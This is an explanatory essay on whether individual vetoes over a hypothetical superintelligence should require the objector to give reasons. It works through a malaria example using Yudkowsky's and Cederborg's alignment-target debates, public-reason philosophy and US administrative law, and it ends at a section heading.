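# Reason-giving requirements for individual vetoes over a superintelligence

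## What is a veto over a superintelligence, and why ask for reasons?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. No one has built one, but people who expect that someone will have argued for more than twenty years about who should direct it. Some of their proposals would give every living person some power to hold it back. The strongest form of that power is an individual veto, which lets one person stop an action the superintelligence would otherwise take. If everyone holds a veto, the system requires unanimity, with silence counted as acceptance. A stricter form of unanimity would require everyone's active consent and be even harder to reach.

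A reason requirement is a rule that a veto counts only if its holder gives reasons that meet a set standard. The idea draws on the legal duty of judges and officials to explain their decisions, and on the view in political philosophy that people who use power over others owe them a justification.

The case for a veto starts from what a majority could do with a superintelligence. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines an AI that picks whichever option beats every other in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51 per cent of humanity agree about everything and have a mild preference for hurting the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The AI would act on that preference, however weak it was. In ordinary politics, persecuting half a country risks civil war, and a majority that barely cares will not take that risk. A superintelligence could remove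 the risk. A veto would protect the minority without relying on the majority's fear of conflict.

### Five people who block the end of malaria

Suppose that a superintelligence proposes to end malaria by altering mosquitoes worldwide. It would release a genetic change that spreads through wild populations until they can no longer carry the parasite. Nearly everyone is glad of the plan, but five people block it:

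- An extortionist, who has no view about mosquitoes. He will lift his block for a large sum.
- A spiteful objector, who wants people in malarial countries to go on suffering. He asks for nothing.
- A religious objector, who holds every species sacred and believes that nobody may remake one.
- A person who feels strongly that the plan is wrong and cannot say why.
- An ecologist, who has evidence that the change could pass into other insects, on which birds and fish feed.

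An extortionist generally blocks an action to be paid for lifting the block, and would not block it if payment were impossible. A spiteful objector blocks it because he wants others to be worse off, and seeks no payment. A sincere dissenter blocks it because she thinks it is wrong or harmful, and would do so even if nobody could pay her. The religious objector, the inarticulate objector and the ecologist are all sincere dissenters.

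If we knew whether each of them would still block when no money could change hands, we could identify the extortionist. We still couldn't tell the spiteful objector from the ecologist, because both would continue to block and they differ only in their motives. An interest in money doesn't prove extortion either. A beekeeper who expects the altered insects to ruin her hives, and who would accept compensation, is a sincere dissenter as long as she would block even if no compensation were available. All five have outwardly done the same thing by saying no, so asking them why is the obvious way to start telling them apart.

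### Why a veto without conditions fails

Suppose that on any given proposal one person in a billion blocks abusively, meaning out of extortion or spite. Among eight billion people that makes eight abusive blocks on average. If people decide independently, the chance that there are none at all is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8 × 10⁹) ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00034,

or about 1 in 3,000. To give a proposal even odds of escaping abuse, the rate would have to fall to about one person in 11.5 billion, which is more people than the planet holds.

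Both assumptions are questionable. Abusive objectors who copy one another would concentrate their vetoes on certain proposals, so the chance that a proposal escapes abuse could be better than 1 in 3,000. But the rate of one in a billion is probably far too low. A veto that is worth money will attract people who had never thought of blackmail, and an extortionist can demand more when an action would do more good, so a plan to end malaria would be a prime target.

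Some people would also object sincerely. If one person in a million thinks it wrong to alter mosquitoes, there are 8,000 sincere dissenters, and malaria would continue even if a filter removed every veto motivated by extortion or spite. A modest reason requirement would remove only these abusive vetoes, so any sincere dissenter could still stop the plan. A more ambitious version would also rate the sincere reasons and set some of them aside. This would let more plans go ahead, but it would override people who are acting in good faith.

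No filter on vetoes solves the problem that people can object to inaction as well as to action. A mother whose child has malaria would veto doing nothing. If the rules let her, the superintelligence would have no permitted option, because someone else would veto acting. A workable veto therefore has to exempt inaction, or some other default, and whoever suffers under the default cannot veto it.

### Yudkowsky's rules on opposition

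The best-known plan for directing a superintelligence on everyone's behalf treats a "no" differently from a "yes", though it does not use vetoes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those predicted wishes agree, rather than simply obey what people say. He called this agreement coherence. It is more than a head count, because a strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent.

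In this scheme opposition counts for more than support. Coherence should be easier to counter than to create, and the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Preventing a narrow range of outcomes takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that predicts our remote future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A warning can therefore carry weight even when the people it protects cannot understand it, which conflicts directly with any rule that others must be able to follow an objector's reasons.

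Yudkowsky discounted opposition he called muddled, which subtracts less from coherence than clear opposition does. A person is muddled when her wishes contradict each other, as when she would not want a banana if she got one but would complain bitterly if she did not. The inarticulate objector to the mosquito plan need not be muddled, because she may object consistently without being able to explain why. She would be muddled if she protested whether malaria ended or continued. Nobody in the scheme has to state a reason, because the AI detects muddle from its model of the person's mind.

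The scheme also gives objectors much less power than a veto would. Their opposition is weighed against others' support, so five objectors would not outweigh billions of people who firmly want malaria gone.

Yudkowsky then demoted these rules in the same paper. Within two days of writing, he came to think he had confused two questions, what program the AI should start from and what kind of world people might choose to live in afterwards. He moved the rules about opposition to the second question, as auxiliary rules that humanity could adopt if it wished. They could appear in the starting program only if, among other things, they did not "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". He worried about lock-in, because if the starting program requires compromise on everything, people who want to drop that requirement must first compromise on how to do so. This worry is stronger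 for a veto. If any one person can block a change to the veto rules, a badly drafted reason requirement could last forever.

Later accounts of the proposal continued to protect determined minorities. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which explains Yudkowsky's view, uses the example of animal-rights activists. It argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be decisive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the proposal in *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of their 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe it as a search for points where people would converge, with shared higher-level principles to fall back on where they would not. They also call the question a distraction for now, arguing that nobody can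 yet give an AI any particular goal.

### How bargaining can reward malice

One proposal for cases where people's wishes do not converge was a parliament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested it for a single person torn between moral theories, and Yudkowsky reused it for humanity. Every person gets a delegate, and the delegates bargain as though a lottery will settle the vote. Each delegate must therefore consider that, if talks fail, the draw may make someone else dictator. Theorists call this fallback a random-dictator baseline.

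Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes the trouble with it. A tiny group of fanatics might believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment a superintelligence can devise. The other delegates would then face a small chance of that outcome, which the fanatics would gladly trade for a large chance of a lesser punishment. If the worst punishment is terrible enough, the heretics' delegates do best to accept the trade and vote for their own clients' punishment. Cederborg later made the general point that people who want to inflict more harm have more bargaining power, because others will give them more to avoid it.

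Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note that he added to the Arbital page in 2023, with some simple numbers. Let 1 per cent of people want to create Hell for all but themselves, and let Hell be 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. Suppose too that the other 99 per cent would all choose Heaven for everyone. An ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

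which is slightly worse than nothing. She should agree to hand the malicious 1 per cent every resource there is, provided that they leave her unharmed. Yudkowsky wrote that they could "steal the entire future" this way, and accepted that this was more than sufficient reason to abandon the random-dictator baseline. He was careful to say that these people want the harm genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic. In the vocabulary of the malaria case they are spiteful objectors, yet the bargaining rules pay them as handsomely as any extortionist.

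An ordinary veto has a gentler fallback because the blocked action simply does not happen. The spiteful objector can keep malaria going but cannot order the creation of a new disease. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, suggested a similar limit in the discussion of his post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. The random dictator would choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, meaning changes that leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off than in that world.

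Cederborg replied that there are no such changes. In his 2025 post, he argued that for a large population, anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone. Two people are enough to produce this result if each is committed to punishing heretics and their definitions of heresy differ so that every human being is a heretic to at least one of them. Any improvement in anyone's life then leaves one of the two worse off by his own standards.

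The argument depends on whether people can be compensated for that kind of offence. One reader answered Cederborg with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic have twenty new cakes to share. The fanatic gains a point for each cake he gets and loses a point for each cake that goes to a heretic. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he comes out two points ahead and every heretic comes out one ahead. This is a Pareto improvement, though not a fair one, and the fanatic's eleven cakes look very much like a ransom. Cederborg responded that some people would regard an AI that lets heretics go unpunished as a moral outrage that no quantity of goods could offset, and that one such person among billions is enough to rule out a Pareto improvement. He has no proof of this claim about what people value, but the arithmetic that gave 1 in 3,000 supports it.

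Another reply is that malice may not survive extrapolation. The Arbital page gives two examples. A man wants revenge on a rival family until someone talks him through what revenge does to civilizations, and a campaigner against green shoes changes his mind when he sees how much bitterness lies behind his campaign. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper has a similar example of a would-be killer who would disown his own hatred. One reader of Cederborg's work guessed that no human being, on full reflection, would still want eternal torture for anyone, while another put the chance that such convictions would dissolve at only 20 per cent. Cederborg again answers that a single exception is enough, and that a person who holds punishment as a basic moral principle may have no factual error for reflection to correct. The reply also helps only if the system acts on predicted wishes. If the veto belongs to people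 as they are now, a spiteful objector can use it immediately.

### Cederborg's rule about preferences

Cederborg's own remedy limits which preferences the AI considers. Under the rule in his 2023 post, the AI takes a preference about a person into account only if it expresses concern for her well-being, or if she approves of the AI taking it into account. This amounts to giving everyone a veto over what other people want to do to them. Because the veto does not cover every action, everyone can have one without bringing the system to a halt. His later post gives the example of Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles. Everybody else would prefer Dave to become someone who does not. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, but one that gives each person real influence over which preferences about that person it adopts would leave him alone. Cederborg considers such influence necessary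 for safety but far from sufficient.

The concern clause leaves a gap. If a neighbour wants Dave changed for the good of his joints, she is expressing concern for his well-being, so on a literal reading her preference counts even if Dave objects.

In the mosquito case, the rule excludes the spiteful objector's preference, because it is about people at risk of malaria, shows no concern for them, and would not have their approval. The rule does not exclude the extortionist's preference, which is for money for himself, or the religious objector's, which is about insects, so both objections stand. But to apply the rule, someone has to find out what each objector actually wants. A spiteful objector who knows the rule will give a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. He can take a plausible one from the ecologist and say that he is worried about the birds and the fish.

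### What a reason requirement has to settle

None of these schemes asks the objector to say anything. A reason requirement does, and it can ask for more or for less. Four standards cover most of the possibilities:

- Bare-statement standard: any stated reason will do.
- Sincerity standard: the stated reason must be the one that moves the objector.
- Intelligibility standard: others must be able to see that the reason counts for the objector by her own values.
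- Shareability standard: others must be able to accept the reason as one that counts for them too.

These standards are not cumulative, so a reason can meet a later one and fail an earlier one. If the spiteful objector gives the ecologist's argument, the reason is shareable but insincere. The religious objector sincerely believes that species are sacred, but many people could not accept that as a reason for themselves. A rule can also combine standards, for instance by requiring a reason to be both sincere and intelligible.

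Someone also has to judge whether a reason meets the standard. This could be, for example, a court, a panel of citizens drawn by lot, or the superintelligence itself. The superintelligence would know the most, but it would be judging vetoes of its own actions.

The outcome may also depend on who bears the burden of proof. An inarticulate objector will probably lose if she must show that her reason is good enough, but may well win if the plan's supporters must show that her reason is not. With eight billion potential objectors and little evidence about most of them, the choice of who bears the burden could decide more cases than the wording of the standard.

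Finally, the rule must specify what happens when a reason fails. The veto could lapse at once, so that the release of altered mosquitoes begins the next morning. It could become a delay, during which the objector looks for better evidence or better wording. Or it could become one consideration among many, which is roughly what Yudkowsky had in mind for muddled opposition. If an action can't be undone, a delay is much more useful to the objector than a lapse, because evidence that an ecologist finds a month after the release comes too late to stop it. But the delay harms the people who catch malaria in the meantime.

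## Does public reason bind a person who says no?

The main philosophical source for the shareability standard is public reason, the requirement that political power be justified by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept. Philosophers usually discuss it as a restraint on people who want to pass laws. A veto-holder wants to stop something, so it isn't obvious that she owes others the same kind of reason. On John Rawls's account she does, but Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, who also defend a form of public reason, think one person can block a law for a reason nobody else shares.

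### Rawls's duty of civility

Rawls, a political philosopher, presented the idea of public reason in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and revised it in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997). He started from the fact that people in free societies disagree about religion and how to live, even when they reason well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists the causes he gave, which he called the burdens of judgment. For example, evidence is often complex and conflicting, concepts are vague, and people with different life experiences weigh the same considerations differently. More discussion won't remove these causes, so citizens need a way to govern together while still disagreeing.

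Rawls's answer depends on his idea of reasonable citizens, who propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them as long as others do. They also accept the burdens of judgment, so they don't expect their own religion or philosophy to convince everyone. This leads to the criterion of reciprocity, which says that citizens may use political power only when they sincerely believe that others could reasonably accept the reasons they give for using it.

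In practice this produces a duty of civility. Citizens should be able to show one another how shared political values, such as equal liberties and equality of opportunity, support the positions they advocate and vote for. Voters should think as if they were legislators. A citizen may bring in a religious argument at any time, provided she also gives adequate public reasons in due course.

The duty covers "no" votes as well as "yes" votes. Suppose that women cannot vote and a referendum would enfranchise them. A man who votes against it because scripture reserves politics for men fails in his duty, just as he would if he voted for the same reason to disenfranchise women who already had the vote. In either case he is deciding what rights women will have without a reason that women of other faiths could accept. The duty requires voters to reason like legislators, and a legislator exercises power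 by defeating a bill as well as by passing one.

Rawls applied the duty to give public reasons only to constitutional essentials (the structure of government and citizens' basic rights) and basic justice (which includes the distribution of income and wealth). On other political questions, citizens could vote according to their whole outlook. If a superintelligence proposed to paint every bridge blue, Rawls would let people object because they hate blue. The duty also doesn't cover private decisions, such as a patient's refusal of treatment.

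The plan to end malaria is harder to classify, because it isn't about voting or basic liberties, but people's health affects almost everything else they can do. Critics of Rawls's limit argue that nearly everything a government does has some effect on rights or resources, and this would be even truer of a superintelligence. Jonathan Quong, who has developed Rawls's theory, drops the limit and applies public reason to laws in general.

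If the duty applies to the mosquito plan, the ecologist satisfies it, because people of every faith depend on the animals that eat insects and other scientists can check her evidence. The religious objector may say that every species is sacred, but that alone does not satisfy the duty. Under the proviso, she must also offer something like the ecologist's argument.

Rawls's demand for sincerity is weaker than the sincerity standard, because he asks only that the objector believe the public reason she gives, even if something else moves her. In a note to *Against the Asymmetric Convergence Model of Public Justification* (2015), James Boettcher cites work by Micah Schwartzman on why a sincere justification need not be a person's main motive. The religious objector therefore passes if the ecologist has convinced her, even though she objected because she believes mosquitoes are sacred. The spiteful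 objector could also pass, if he believed the evidence about birds and fish.

### What changes when the duty decides whether a veto counts

Rawls held that civility is a moral duty that the law may not enforce. A voter who ignores it has behaved badly, but officials still count her vote. Under a reason requirement, they would throw out her veto for the same failure.

Veto-holders should arguably be held to a stricter standard than voters, because a valid veto always decides the outcome and one vote among millions rarely does. Rawls put heavier duties on judges and elected officials because they use collective power most directly, and a person who can halt a worldwide plan on her own has more power than most of them.

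However, enforcement creates problems that a moral duty doesn't. An objector loses her veto if whoever judges her reasons wrongly rejects them. She also has an incentive to invent an acceptable reason, which she has little need to do when nobody can disqualify her veto.

Enforcement also weakens a common defence of public reason. Critics call the idea self-defeating because reasonable people disagree about it, so it seems to fail its own test. One reply is that the principle doesn't have to pass, since it only describes when power is legitimate and exercises no power itself. That reply no longer works once a court or panel can cancel someone's veto for having the wrong sort of reason. Cancelling the veto is an exercise of power, so under public reason the objector could demand a justification that she can reasonably accept.

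Defenders could still argue that the requirement passes the test because it follows from an ideal that everyone shares, such as respect for persons. But an ideal vague enough for everyone to share may not imply anything as specific as a shareability standard.

### Why Gaus and Vallier let one person block

Gaus and Vallier reach a much more permissive view of objections. The argument runs as follows:

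1. Nobody is naturally under anyone else's authority, so coercing people needs a justification and leaving them alone does not.
2. The justification must reach each person under the law. It isn't enough to persuade most of them, or to be right.
3. People have different beliefs and values, so a reason that justifies a law to one person may do nothing for another.
4. A law is therefore justified only if each person has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to endorse it.
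5. A defeater is a reason that is enough to prevent the law from being justified to the person who holds it. If even one person has a defeater, the law is not justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls the presumption in step 1 the Liberty Principle and the condition in step 4 the Public Justification Principle.

Philosophers call this a convergence view, because people can converge on a law for separate reasons. A mother might support the mosquito plan for her child's sake, and a pastor because his faith commands him to heal the sick. Neither has to share the other's reason. Consensus views, including Rawls's view as it is usually read, allow only reasons that everyone could accept.

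Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, objects that consensus discriminates against communities of faith and threatens religious exemptions from general laws. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends convergence but says it is still a minority position.

Convergence theorists don't accept just anything as a reason. The encyclopedia's article on public justification gives exact definitions of intelligibility and shareability, and of a test between them called accessibility. Each applies here to a reason offered by a person called A:

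- Intelligible: members of the public regard the reason as justified for A by A's own evaluative standards.
- Accessible: members of the public regard the reason as justified for A by evaluative standards that everyone shares.
- Shareable: members of the public regard the reason as justified for every member, including A, by evaluative standards that everyone shares.

Evaluative standards are the methods people use to tell good reasons from bad, such as scientific testing or the interpretation of scripture. The religious objector's reason is intelligible if an atheist can see that it follows from her scripture, read by rules that her community takes seriously. Suppose a biologist concludes from ambiguous field data that the genetic change will spread to other insects. The biologist's reason is accessible if a colleague who reads the same data differently can see that it rests on methods they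 both accept. It would be shareable if the evidence became strong enough to justify the same conclusion for everyone.

The convergence view requires only that reasons be intelligible, whether they are for a law or against it. Boettcher calls the view asymmetric convergence because the mosquito plan is justified only if each of eight billion people has a sufficient reason to endorse it, while one person's reason against it is enough to defeat it. Any one of the 8,000 sincere dissenters imagined earlier could therefore defeat the plan, provided that her reason was intelligible.

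### Worse than nothing, or only second best?

The standard objection is that hardly any law could survive so many possible defeaters. Gaus replies that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule at all. As Andrew Lister (2011) explains in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, when there are several proposals, a person has a defeater for one only if she ranks it below having no law on the subject. Liking another proposal better is not enough. Gaus also drops any proposal that everyone thinks worse than some other, and lets a vote or another reasonable procedure choose among the rest.

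Suppose that the superintelligence could also offer an effective vaccine, or a local release of mosquitoes whose altered genes disappear after a few generations. Three people might rank the options like this:

| | Mother of a child at risk | Ecologist | Religious objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Worldwide release | Vaccine | Vaccine |
| Second | Local release | Local release | Do nothing |
| Third | Vaccine | Do nothing | Local release |
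| Last | Do nothing | Worldwide release | Worldwide release |

The vaccine is the only plan that all three people prefer to doing nothing. The mother likes it least of the three plans but has no defeater against it. The religious objector can stop both releases without leaving anyone unprotected from malaria. A superintelligence should be unusually good at finding such alternatives, so vetoes would do less harm than in an ordinary legislature. But the spiteful objector wants malaria to continue, so if his ranking counts, he can veto all three plans.

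A reason requirement could therefore be modest. An objector would have to explain why the action is worse than doing nothing by her own values, and it would not be enough to say that she can think of a better one. The extortionist cannot honestly do this, because he has no view about mosquitoes.

The result also depends on which options are bundled together. If the superintelligence offered the worldwide release together with a cure for cancer, the religious objector might reluctantly prefer the package to nothing, and she would then lose her defeater. Gaus would assess laws separately unless they strongly affect one another, so a smoking ban and a corn subsidy need separate justifications. Under that rule, the release would need its own justification, and she would keep her defeater.

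Lister thinks the method still needs too many contestable assumptions. Reasonable people disagree about how to measure coercion and about which moral preferences count as reasonable, so they will also disagree about which laws qualify. He concludes that public justification can be an ideal but can't set the threshold at which a law gains authority. A reason requirement needs such a threshold because each veto must either count or not.

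Paul Billingham, in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, describes a related dilemma. If convergence theorists permit laws that some citizens do not believe to be publicly justified, they allow the moral authoritarianism they set out to avoid. If they require citizens to agree that a law is publicly justified, few or no laws will pass. A veto system would face the same problem whenever a judge told an objector that her reason was not a defeater.

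### Is doing nothing neutral?

The case for asymmetry depends on its first premise, that coercion needs a justification and leaving people alone does not. Boettcher disputed this premise in a 2015 paper and summarizes his argument in *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (2017). If a state declines to regulate employment or guarantee health care, some workers may have little choice but to accept whatever terms employers offer, which Marxists call structural coercion.

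Boettcher needs the Marxist theory only to be intelligible, since convergence theorists ask nothing more of a defeater, and he does not fully endorse it himself. Some citizens will then have a defeater against regulation, and others will have one against leaving the market alone. No system of property can satisfy everyone, and doing nothing is as contested as any law.

Malaria is a less clear case. A parasite doesn't coerce anyone, so a child who dies because a stranger vetoed the plan has been terribly harmed but, on most accounts, not coerced. Boettcher's argument would apply more directly if the superintelligence also stopped health ministries from releasing the mosquitoes themselves. An individual veto blocks only the superintelligence, so for people at risk it works like a refusal to help. Some defences of public reason seem to assume that such a refusal needs no public justification.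 The encyclopedia's article on public reason calls the presumption behind these defences controversial.

Inaction does leave coercion in place if the superintelligence proposes to free people held in debt bondage and their captor vetoes the proposal. *Does Convergence Liberalism Risk Anarchy?* argues that convergence liberals can escape the charge of anarchy only if private coercion, like state coercion, needs public justification. On that view, the captor must justify the bondage to his captives. He can't, so he has no legitimate default to protect. The mother can't use this argument, because nobody is coercing her child.

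Requiring justification only for coercion also weakens the religious objector's case. Boettcher understands coercion as a powerful agent's use of enforceable constraints to determine another agent's will. Someone who releases insects doesn't tell her what to do or threaten her if she refuses. Under this rule, the release may not need a justification, and her objection would then be irrelevant.

The philosopher Colin Bird offers her a better argument, which Boettcher discusses. Bird imagines a voluntary state lottery whose proceeds pay for voluntary programmes that promote a particular idea of the good life. Although the state forces nobody to do anything, Bird thinks citizens are entitled to complain when it acts in their name in ways they cannot condone.

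Boettcher replies with the example of a neighbourhood association that raises money through game nights and spends it on youth programmes that some residents dislike. He thinks the association doesn't owe those residents a public justification, but a state would, because people can't easily opt out of it, its laws rest on coercion, and its institutions have the final say.

A superintelligence acting for all humanity would resemble the state more than the neighbourhood association, because nobody could move out of its reach and there might be no higher authority to appeal to. The religious objector therefore has a fair claim to a justification, even if the mosquitoes coerce no one. But the mother lives under the same system. If its rules let a stranger decide that her child will stay at risk, she has the same claim to a justification of those rules.

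### Lister's two tests

Lister argues that public reason can take two forms, which differ in what happens when a justification fails. Under a coercion test, the law must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and if it isn't, there is no law. Under a reasons-for-decisions test, the reasons behind the decision must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Decision-makers set aside any reason that fails this test and decide on the others.

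If the worldwide release counts as coercive, then under the coercion test the religious objector can stop it, because she has an intelligible reason and ranks the release below doing nothing. Nobody weighs her belief against the malaria deaths, and she doesn't owe the mother a reason for letting malaria continue. The deaths give the mother a reason to endorse the plan, but they don't make it acceptable to someone who thinks that altering a species is forbidden whatever the benefit.

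If a panel applies the reasons-for-decisions test, it sets aside both the sanctity of species and the pastor's commandment to heal the sick. It then weighs the suffering that malaria causes against the risk to birds and fish. The panel could decide either way, depending mostly on how likely the genetic change is to spread. The test doesn't treat doing nothing as the default, so a decision to leave malaria alone would also have to rest on shared reasons.

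This second test does bind a person who says no, but it also takes away her veto. Suppose the ecologist gave a sincere and shareable reason, and she believes that the shared reasons, taken together, count against the release. If the panel decides that the ecological risk is worth taking, she is still overruled. Lister permits this in his 2013 book *Public Reason and Political Community*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He requires only that a law have a plausible justification from shared reasons, even if some reasonable citizens think those reasons count against it.

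A veto with a shareability standard therefore matches neither of Lister's tests. It takes its restriction on reasons from one and its power to block from the other:

| | One objector can block | Decision-makers weigh the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Any intelligible reason counts | Coercion test | Weighing of all intelligible reasons |
| Only shared reasons count | Veto with a shareability standard | Reasons-for-decisions test |

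The review briefly notes that such mixtures are possible. A veto with a shareability standard is awkward to defend, because the argument for each part doesn't support the other. Gaus and Vallier let one person block a law because it must be justified to her by her own standards, so they give no ground for rejecting her reason when others don't share it. Lister excludes unshared reasons so that citizens can decide together, which doesn't justify letting one of them overrule the rest. The mixture may still be a sensible compromise, because it would protect the ecologist from a panel that underrates her evidence without letting a belief that few people hold keep malaria going.

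Lister prefers the reasons-for-decisions test because he values civic friendship. He argues that when citizens decide on grounds they all recognize, the decision belongs to them jointly. Boettcher also applies public justification to political decisions rather than to coercion. In his version, each reasonable citizen must have sufficient and accessible reasons to endorse a decision over its alternatives, and inaction is not the default.

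The reviewer thinks civic friendship favours the coercion test, because religious people who cannot use the reasons that matter most to them will feel alienated from politics, and because it isn't friendly to force someone to obey a law that she thinks the shared reasons count against. These are good points for the religious objector and the ecologist, but they overlook the mother. A stranger has blocked protection for her child for a reason she cannot accept, which doesn't look like civic friendship.

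Lister's test has costs of its own, as he admits. It may make paternalistic laws easier to justify and abortion rights harder.

### Who counts as reasonable?

Both tests are restricted to reasonable people because otherwise one bigot could block a law against discrimination. Chad Van Schoelandt (2014), in *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason*, examines the problem through an example of Quong's. If coercion must rest on reasons accessible to all citizens, it seems nobody may use it to protect basic rights against deeply illiberal people. The paper takes "The answer is…. You shoot him" as its epigraph, a line from the philosopher Burton Dreben.

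The spiteful objector is this kind of dissenter. He values suffering in malarial countries, and anyone can see that the plan frustrates that value, so his reason may well be intelligible, however repellent. Theorists exclude people like him through idealization, asking what reasons a person would have with better information, reasoning or attitudes. Gaus defends some idealization on the ground that real people may withhold agreement out of "obstinacy, selfishness, laziness, perversity, or confusion".

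Rawls idealizes citizens' attitudes as well as their reasoning. On his view, the law need not be acceptable to a spiteful objector, because such a person doesn't offer others fair terms of cooperation. Quong addresses public justification to an idealized public whose members already accept basic liberal commitments, such as the freedom and equality of citizens.

Quong adds that only a foundational disagreement, in which people share no premises to argue from, can block state action. In his view, reasonable people never disagree about justice in this way, because they all appeal to public values. Lister objects that the same definition of "reasonable" would also prevent disagreements about the good life from blocking laws, although Quong wants them to.

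Gaus idealizes less, asking what real people would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments. This may not exclude the spiteful objector. If he hates people in malarial countries because of a false story about them, better reasoning might end his hatred. But if he holds their suffering to be good in itself, better reasoning may not change that. Cederborg makes the same point about extrapolation.

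According to the encyclopedia's article on public justification, Van Schoelandt himself holds that public justification applies to the moral demands people make on one another, whether or not force backs them. This seems to leave room for stopping the spiteful objector by force without first finding a reason he would accept.

Whether the religious objector's reason counts can depend on the method. Rawls could consider her a reasonable citizen and still exclude her reason. Gaus would count her reason unless it rests on a mistake that she would correct. For instance, she may think the plan would replace the mosquitoes with a new species. If moderate reflection would show her that it wouldn't, she might have no defeater left.

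Defenders of heavy idealization point out that "unreasonable" is a technical term. Calling someone unreasonable means only that a law need not be acceptable to him, and he may keep all his moral and political rights. A reason requirement that excluded unreasonable people would remove that reassurance, because they would lose a veto that everyone else has. It could also discard good information, such as a spiteful man's warning about a danger to crops that everyone else missed. Judging each reason separately, instead of disqualifying people for their character, would avoid this.

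Joseph Raz and David Enoch have both criticized idealization, and the encyclopedia presents the problem as a dilemma. Too little idealization lets bigots' objections defeat a law's justification, but too much makes it unclear in what sense the law is justified to the real people who must obey it. Almost all of them may fall outside the public whose acceptance counts. Nicholas Wolterstorff adds that it is patronizing to coerce someone based on what an idealized version of her would accept.

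The dilemma is especially serious for a veto, which exists so that a person can refuse what others think she ought to accept. If the rules idealize her enough, others can always answer her refusal by saying that a better-informed version of her would have agreed.

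## Who must give reasons in law, and who may refuse without any?

Public reason is a moral ideal that no court enforces against voters. Many officials, however, have a legal duty to explain their decisions, and judges can overturn a decision if the explanation is missing or inadequate. A reason requirement would put a similar duty on veto-holders. But the law also lets a patient refuse an operation, or a citizen vote against a candidate, without explaining why, even if the reason is silly. The officials' duty is therefore a good precedent only if a veto-holder is more like an official than like a patient or a voter.

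### What officials have to explain

Section 555(e) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *5 U.S.C. § 555*, requires a federal agency that denies a written request to promptly notify the person who made it and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can omit the statement if it is confirming an earlier denial or if the denial explains itself. OpenJurist lists 502 court decisions that apply section 555, the latest being *Coinbase v. SEC* in January 2025, although it holds few opinions from recent years. A veto is also a denial, so section 555(e) is a natural model for a reason requirement, but on its own it requires little more than the bare-statement standard.

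Courts ask for more, because they also strike down agency decisions that are arbitrary or capricious. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed a road safety agency's decision to scrap a rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had concluded that too many drivers would detach the belts, but it never discussed requiring airbags alone. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. An agency normally fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives a wildly implausible explanation.

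Under that test, a veto-holder's reason would have to fit the plan she blocks. The ecologist has evidence that an altered gene could spread to other insects, which counts against the worldwide release of mosquitoes but not against a vaccine. It also wouldn't be enough for her to say that nobody knows what the release will do. The Court accepted that an agency may act on serious doubts, but said it can't just recite "substantial uncertainty". The agency must explain the available evidence and, usually, why it is acting before looking for more.

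An agency must also defend a decision in court on the reasons it gave when it made the decision. The US Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought while the SEC was considering plans to reorganize the company. The SEC relied on principles of fairness that it thought courts had already established, but the Court found none that covered the case. The SEC then offered a better argument, about managers' power over a reorganization. The Court refused to uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not based its decision on it.

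The penalty was mild. The SEC reconsidered, adopted the better argument and reached the same result, which the US Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The road safety agency also got to reconsider its rule. An objector whose veto lapsed as soon as her reason failed would be worse off than either agency. Suppose the ecologist first argues that the release will starve bats, and a panel finds that bats eat few mosquitoes. If she had the same chance as the SEC, she could return with her evidence about birds and fish. The release would have to wait in the meantime, because only her veto is holding it back.

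The *Chenery* rule applies to agencies, but not to lower courts or Congress. An appeal court will uphold a lower court's judgment if the result is right, even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal laws on grounds other than those Congress stated. The Court treats agencies differently because Congress has left certain policy choices to them alone, and a judge who supplied the missing reason would be making the choice for them. A veto also belongs to its holder alone, but a panel could support the ecologist's objection with a better argument without making the choice for her, provided that she agreed with the argument.

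### Britain, South Africa and the European Union

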